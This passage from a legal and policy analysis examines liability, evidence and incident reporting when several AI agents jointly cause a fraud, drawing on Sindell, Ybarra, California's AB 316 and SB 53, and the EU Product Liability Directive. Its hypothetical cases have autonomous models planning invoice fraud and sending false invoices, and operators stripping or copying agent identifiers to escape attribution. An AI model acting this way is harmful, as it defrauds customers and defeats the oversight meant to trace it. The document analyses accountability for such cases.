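The court in *Sindell* also rejected two broader theories. It found that the drug companies had not acted together just because they copied each other's testing and marketing methods. This counts against treating the four collection agents' developers as partners because their agents behaved alike. The court also declined to hold the whole drug industry liable for following a common safety standard. An earlier federal case had allowed a similar claim against six makers of blasting caps, who made up almost the entire American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. The frontier AI industry is closer in size to the blasting cap industry than to the drug industry, so this theory might be more useful there if developers left their safety testing to a shared body.

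The third case concerns who holds the evidence. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (California Supreme Court, 1944), a patient had his appendix removed and woke with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court required everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured it, to explain what they did. They only had to explain, and some of them might still clear themselves at trial.

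Defrauded customers are in a similar position, because the operator and the developers hold nearly all the records. But the inference of negligence in *Ybarra* required the kind of injury that ordinarily happens only when someone is careless, and there isn't yet enough experience with AI systems to say that about an autonomous fraud. The patient had also placed himself in the defendants' care, whereas the customers may never have heard of Developer 1. The developer of an open-weight model may have no records with which to explain what happened. The court also confined its ruling to patients injured while unconscious, although its reasoning is broader.

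In all three cases, the courts chose between an injured person and defendants who were probably careless. A regulatory penalty involves no such choice, because nobody goes uncompensated if the state fails to collect it. SB 53 also penalizes developers for their own breaches, not for the theft. If a court borrowed *Summers* to presume that a theft pertained to Developer 1's model, it might punish the company for not reporting something it had no part in. A duty to explain, as in *Ybarra*, would be easier to apply here, as long as silence led to further investigation and not automatically to a penalty.

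### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a way to ensure accountability when AI causes harm.

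Developer 1 therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that A committed the fraud on its own. The operator used both models, so it can't make this argument about either. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The California Legislature's floor analysis (2025) notes that late amendments clarified the bill's effect on such defences and evidence.

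Developer 1 could therefore still argue that B caused the loss. On the most natural reading, the ban covers only AI that the defendant developed, modified or used, and Developer 1 did none of these things to B. But Developer 1 would have to blame Developer 2 or the operator rather than B itself, because B is neither a person nor an entity. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because AB 316 stops a company from blaming its own model but does not help a court choose between two companies.

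An AI's autonomy can bring a theft within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but under AB 316 defendants can't use that autonomy as a defense when the victims sue. AB 316 would probably not affect a case seeking penalties for a missing report, since nobody in that case alleges that the AI harmed the plaintiff.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and lets victims claim from the maker of the whole product, which avoids some attribution problems. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

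The directive doesn't cover the invoice theft. It covers only damage suffered by natural persons, and that damage must result from death, injury, harm to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a French AI news site, likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand are strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

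Suppose a company sells a home-management agent in which Model A decides when the boiler needs servicing and Model B operates its controls. The boiler explodes and injures a tenant. The tenant can claim from the seller without finding out which model failed. If Model B was a defective component that made the product defective, its developer is liable too, unless it proves that the fault came from the seller's design or instructions. The tenant can collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. The tenant receives no less if an outsider helped cause the damage.

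A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
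- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

This test does not consider computing power, so the 5×10^25 FLOP fine-tune might not count as substantial, while a tiny fine-tune that made a model broadly malicious might.

Fine-tuning also complicates two defences. A modifier is not liable if the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so there may be no such part. The original developer is not liable if the defect probably arose after release, unless it came from a substantial modification within the developer's control. Control includes authorising other people's modifications, so a licence that invites everyone to fine-tune a model might count as control, though a court could easily find that reading too broad. Free and open-source software is outside the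 directive if it is developed and supplied non-commercially, but The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that a company building it into a commercial product may still be liable.

#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a trace. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes causation when the damage is typical of a proven defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

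None of these rules identifies the faulty component. If the seller is bankrupt and the tenant sues Developer 2, the tenant will struggle to show that B was probably defective as long as A is equally likely to be the faulty component. The directive would also help less if four separately sold agents caused the damage together, because the tenant would have to prove a defect in each product.

National law can give the tenant more evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers. A court could therefore request Developer 1's records even if the tenant sues only the seller. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but the court will not presume a defect because of the refusal.

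Italy has gone further for AI systems with a decree, in force since September 30, 2026, that lets courts order parties and non-parties to disclose system logs and information on human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The decree also presumes that a breach of the EU's AI Act caused the damage if the damage derives from that breach. It covers contractual and other civil claims, so it could help in a case about lost money. But a non-party that withholds its logs pays at most €10,000, which would do little to deter a company facing a billion-dollar claim.

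#### Application dates

The directive applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and member states had until December 9 to change their national laws. In late October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced in making these changes and Spain as at an early stage. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so the two regimes will overlap for about ten years. In the United Kingdom, a similar proposal to treat software and AI as products is open for consultation until January 14, 2027.

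The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A rule based on what a model can do would be easier to apply in advance than one based on what it did, but a court would still need to connect a particular company to the loss.

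### How certain a decision-maker has to be

An early report can rest on weak evidence because it is cheap to file and the developer can correct it later. If a report costs $20,000 in staff time, and reporting a real incident saves $1 million by helping others stop the same fraud, filing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the incident is real is above 2 percent. New York and Illinois require a reasonable belief, which is a higher standard than that but still much lower than proof.

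A penalty requires more. The attorney general has to prove that the developer breached its own duties, and the usual standard in California civil cases is that a claim is more likely true than not. If Developer 2's staff discussed B's false invoices by email and decided to say nothing, that could be strong evidence of a breach even if nobody works out how much of the theft was due to B. Uncertainty about attribution helps a developer more if it investigated honestly and concluded that its model was not involved.

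A negligence claim for damages generally uses the same standard of proof but also requires proof of fault, causation and the amount of the loss. *Summers* and *Sindell* relax only the requirement to prove that a particular defendant caused the injury.

There is little reason to use one rule for early reports, penalties and damages. The contributor rule suits early reports, because missing a developer is worse than including one too many. A penalty should depend on what the developer itself knew and did. For damages, the European approach of starting with the company that sold the whole product seems sensible, as long as victims can also claim from the developers if that company cannot pay.

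### Duplicate reports and no reports

The contributor rule will produce duplicate reports. If all four developers report the payment-service thefts and each gives the total loss, an official who adds up the figures will count $4.8 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The form would prevent this if it had a shared incident number, a field for other companies' models, and separate boxes for the developer's own part of the loss and the total. These are small changes, and duplicate reports are useful for checking one developer's account against another's.

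The opposite failure is more dangerous. Each developer may see only part of the event and expect a competitor with better records to report it. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of problem as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose *n* developers all know of an incident, each loses *L* if nobody reports it, and reporting costs *c*. If they all follow the same strategy and none gains by changing it, then:

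chance that one developer stays silent = (c/L)^(1/(n − 1))

chance that all stay silent = (c/L)^(n/(n − 1))

If reporting costs a tenth of the loss from silence, each of two developers stays silent 10 percent of the time, and both stay silent 1 percent of the time. With four developers, each stays silent about 46 percent of the time, and all four about 4.6 percent. An incident is therefore more likely to go unreported when more companies know about it.

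The model assumes that one report satisfies everyone. SB 53 seems to avoid this by giving each frontier developer its own duty to report, so one developer cannot rely on another's report. But a developer can still convince itself that the incident pertained only to another developer's AI model.

Under the Product Liability Directive, if a victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A frontier AI law could similarly require an operator to name the models in its system within a fixed time, and penalise operators that don't. The developers would then learn of the incident from the operator, the one company that knew about all of them.

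### Identifiers, joint investigations and preserved logs

Better records would reduce the need for these rules. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual agents and ways of linking an agent's actions to a person or company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending existing login protocols so that an agent carries a credential showing who authorised it and what it may do. Arbel and colleagues (2026) propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI agents would run.

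In the invoice example, a signed identifier on each email request could let the email provider see which operator and which copy of B had made it. The identifiers could show that A had planned the fraud only if the messages between models carried them too, and they would not show what either model knew. An operator running an open-weight model could also remove the identifier or copy someone else's, so services would have to refuse requests without a valid signature.

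A permanent identifier would also let websites track a customer's agent across services. Temporary identifiers would reduce this risk if only the company that issued them could link them to a person, and only under a court order. But that company would then hold a sensitive database.

Joint investigation has a different drawback. Developers 1 and 2 are competitors, and their logs may reveal how their models work. After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged independent investigations of root causes. American air-accident investigations are one possible template. The National Transportation Safety Board lets airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, and federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. The new German procedure offers another safeguard. A&O Shearman explain that a court-appointed expert can examine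 source code or training data before the opposing side sees it, which also keeps co-defendants from learning each other's secrets.

Storage is probably the smallest part of what small operators would pay to preserve logs under proposals such as the default retention period that Ezell and colleagues suggested in 2025. An operator with 10,000 runs a day, at 2 megabytes each, would accumulate about 3.6 terabytes in six months, which would cost about $72 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Protecting customers' private correspondence from theft and answering demands for disclosure would cost far more. A lighter duty to preserve logs could apply to agents that cannot spend money or change other people's systems. Small operators could also send an outside party a hash of each day's trace, which would reveal none of the trace's contents but would expose any later change.
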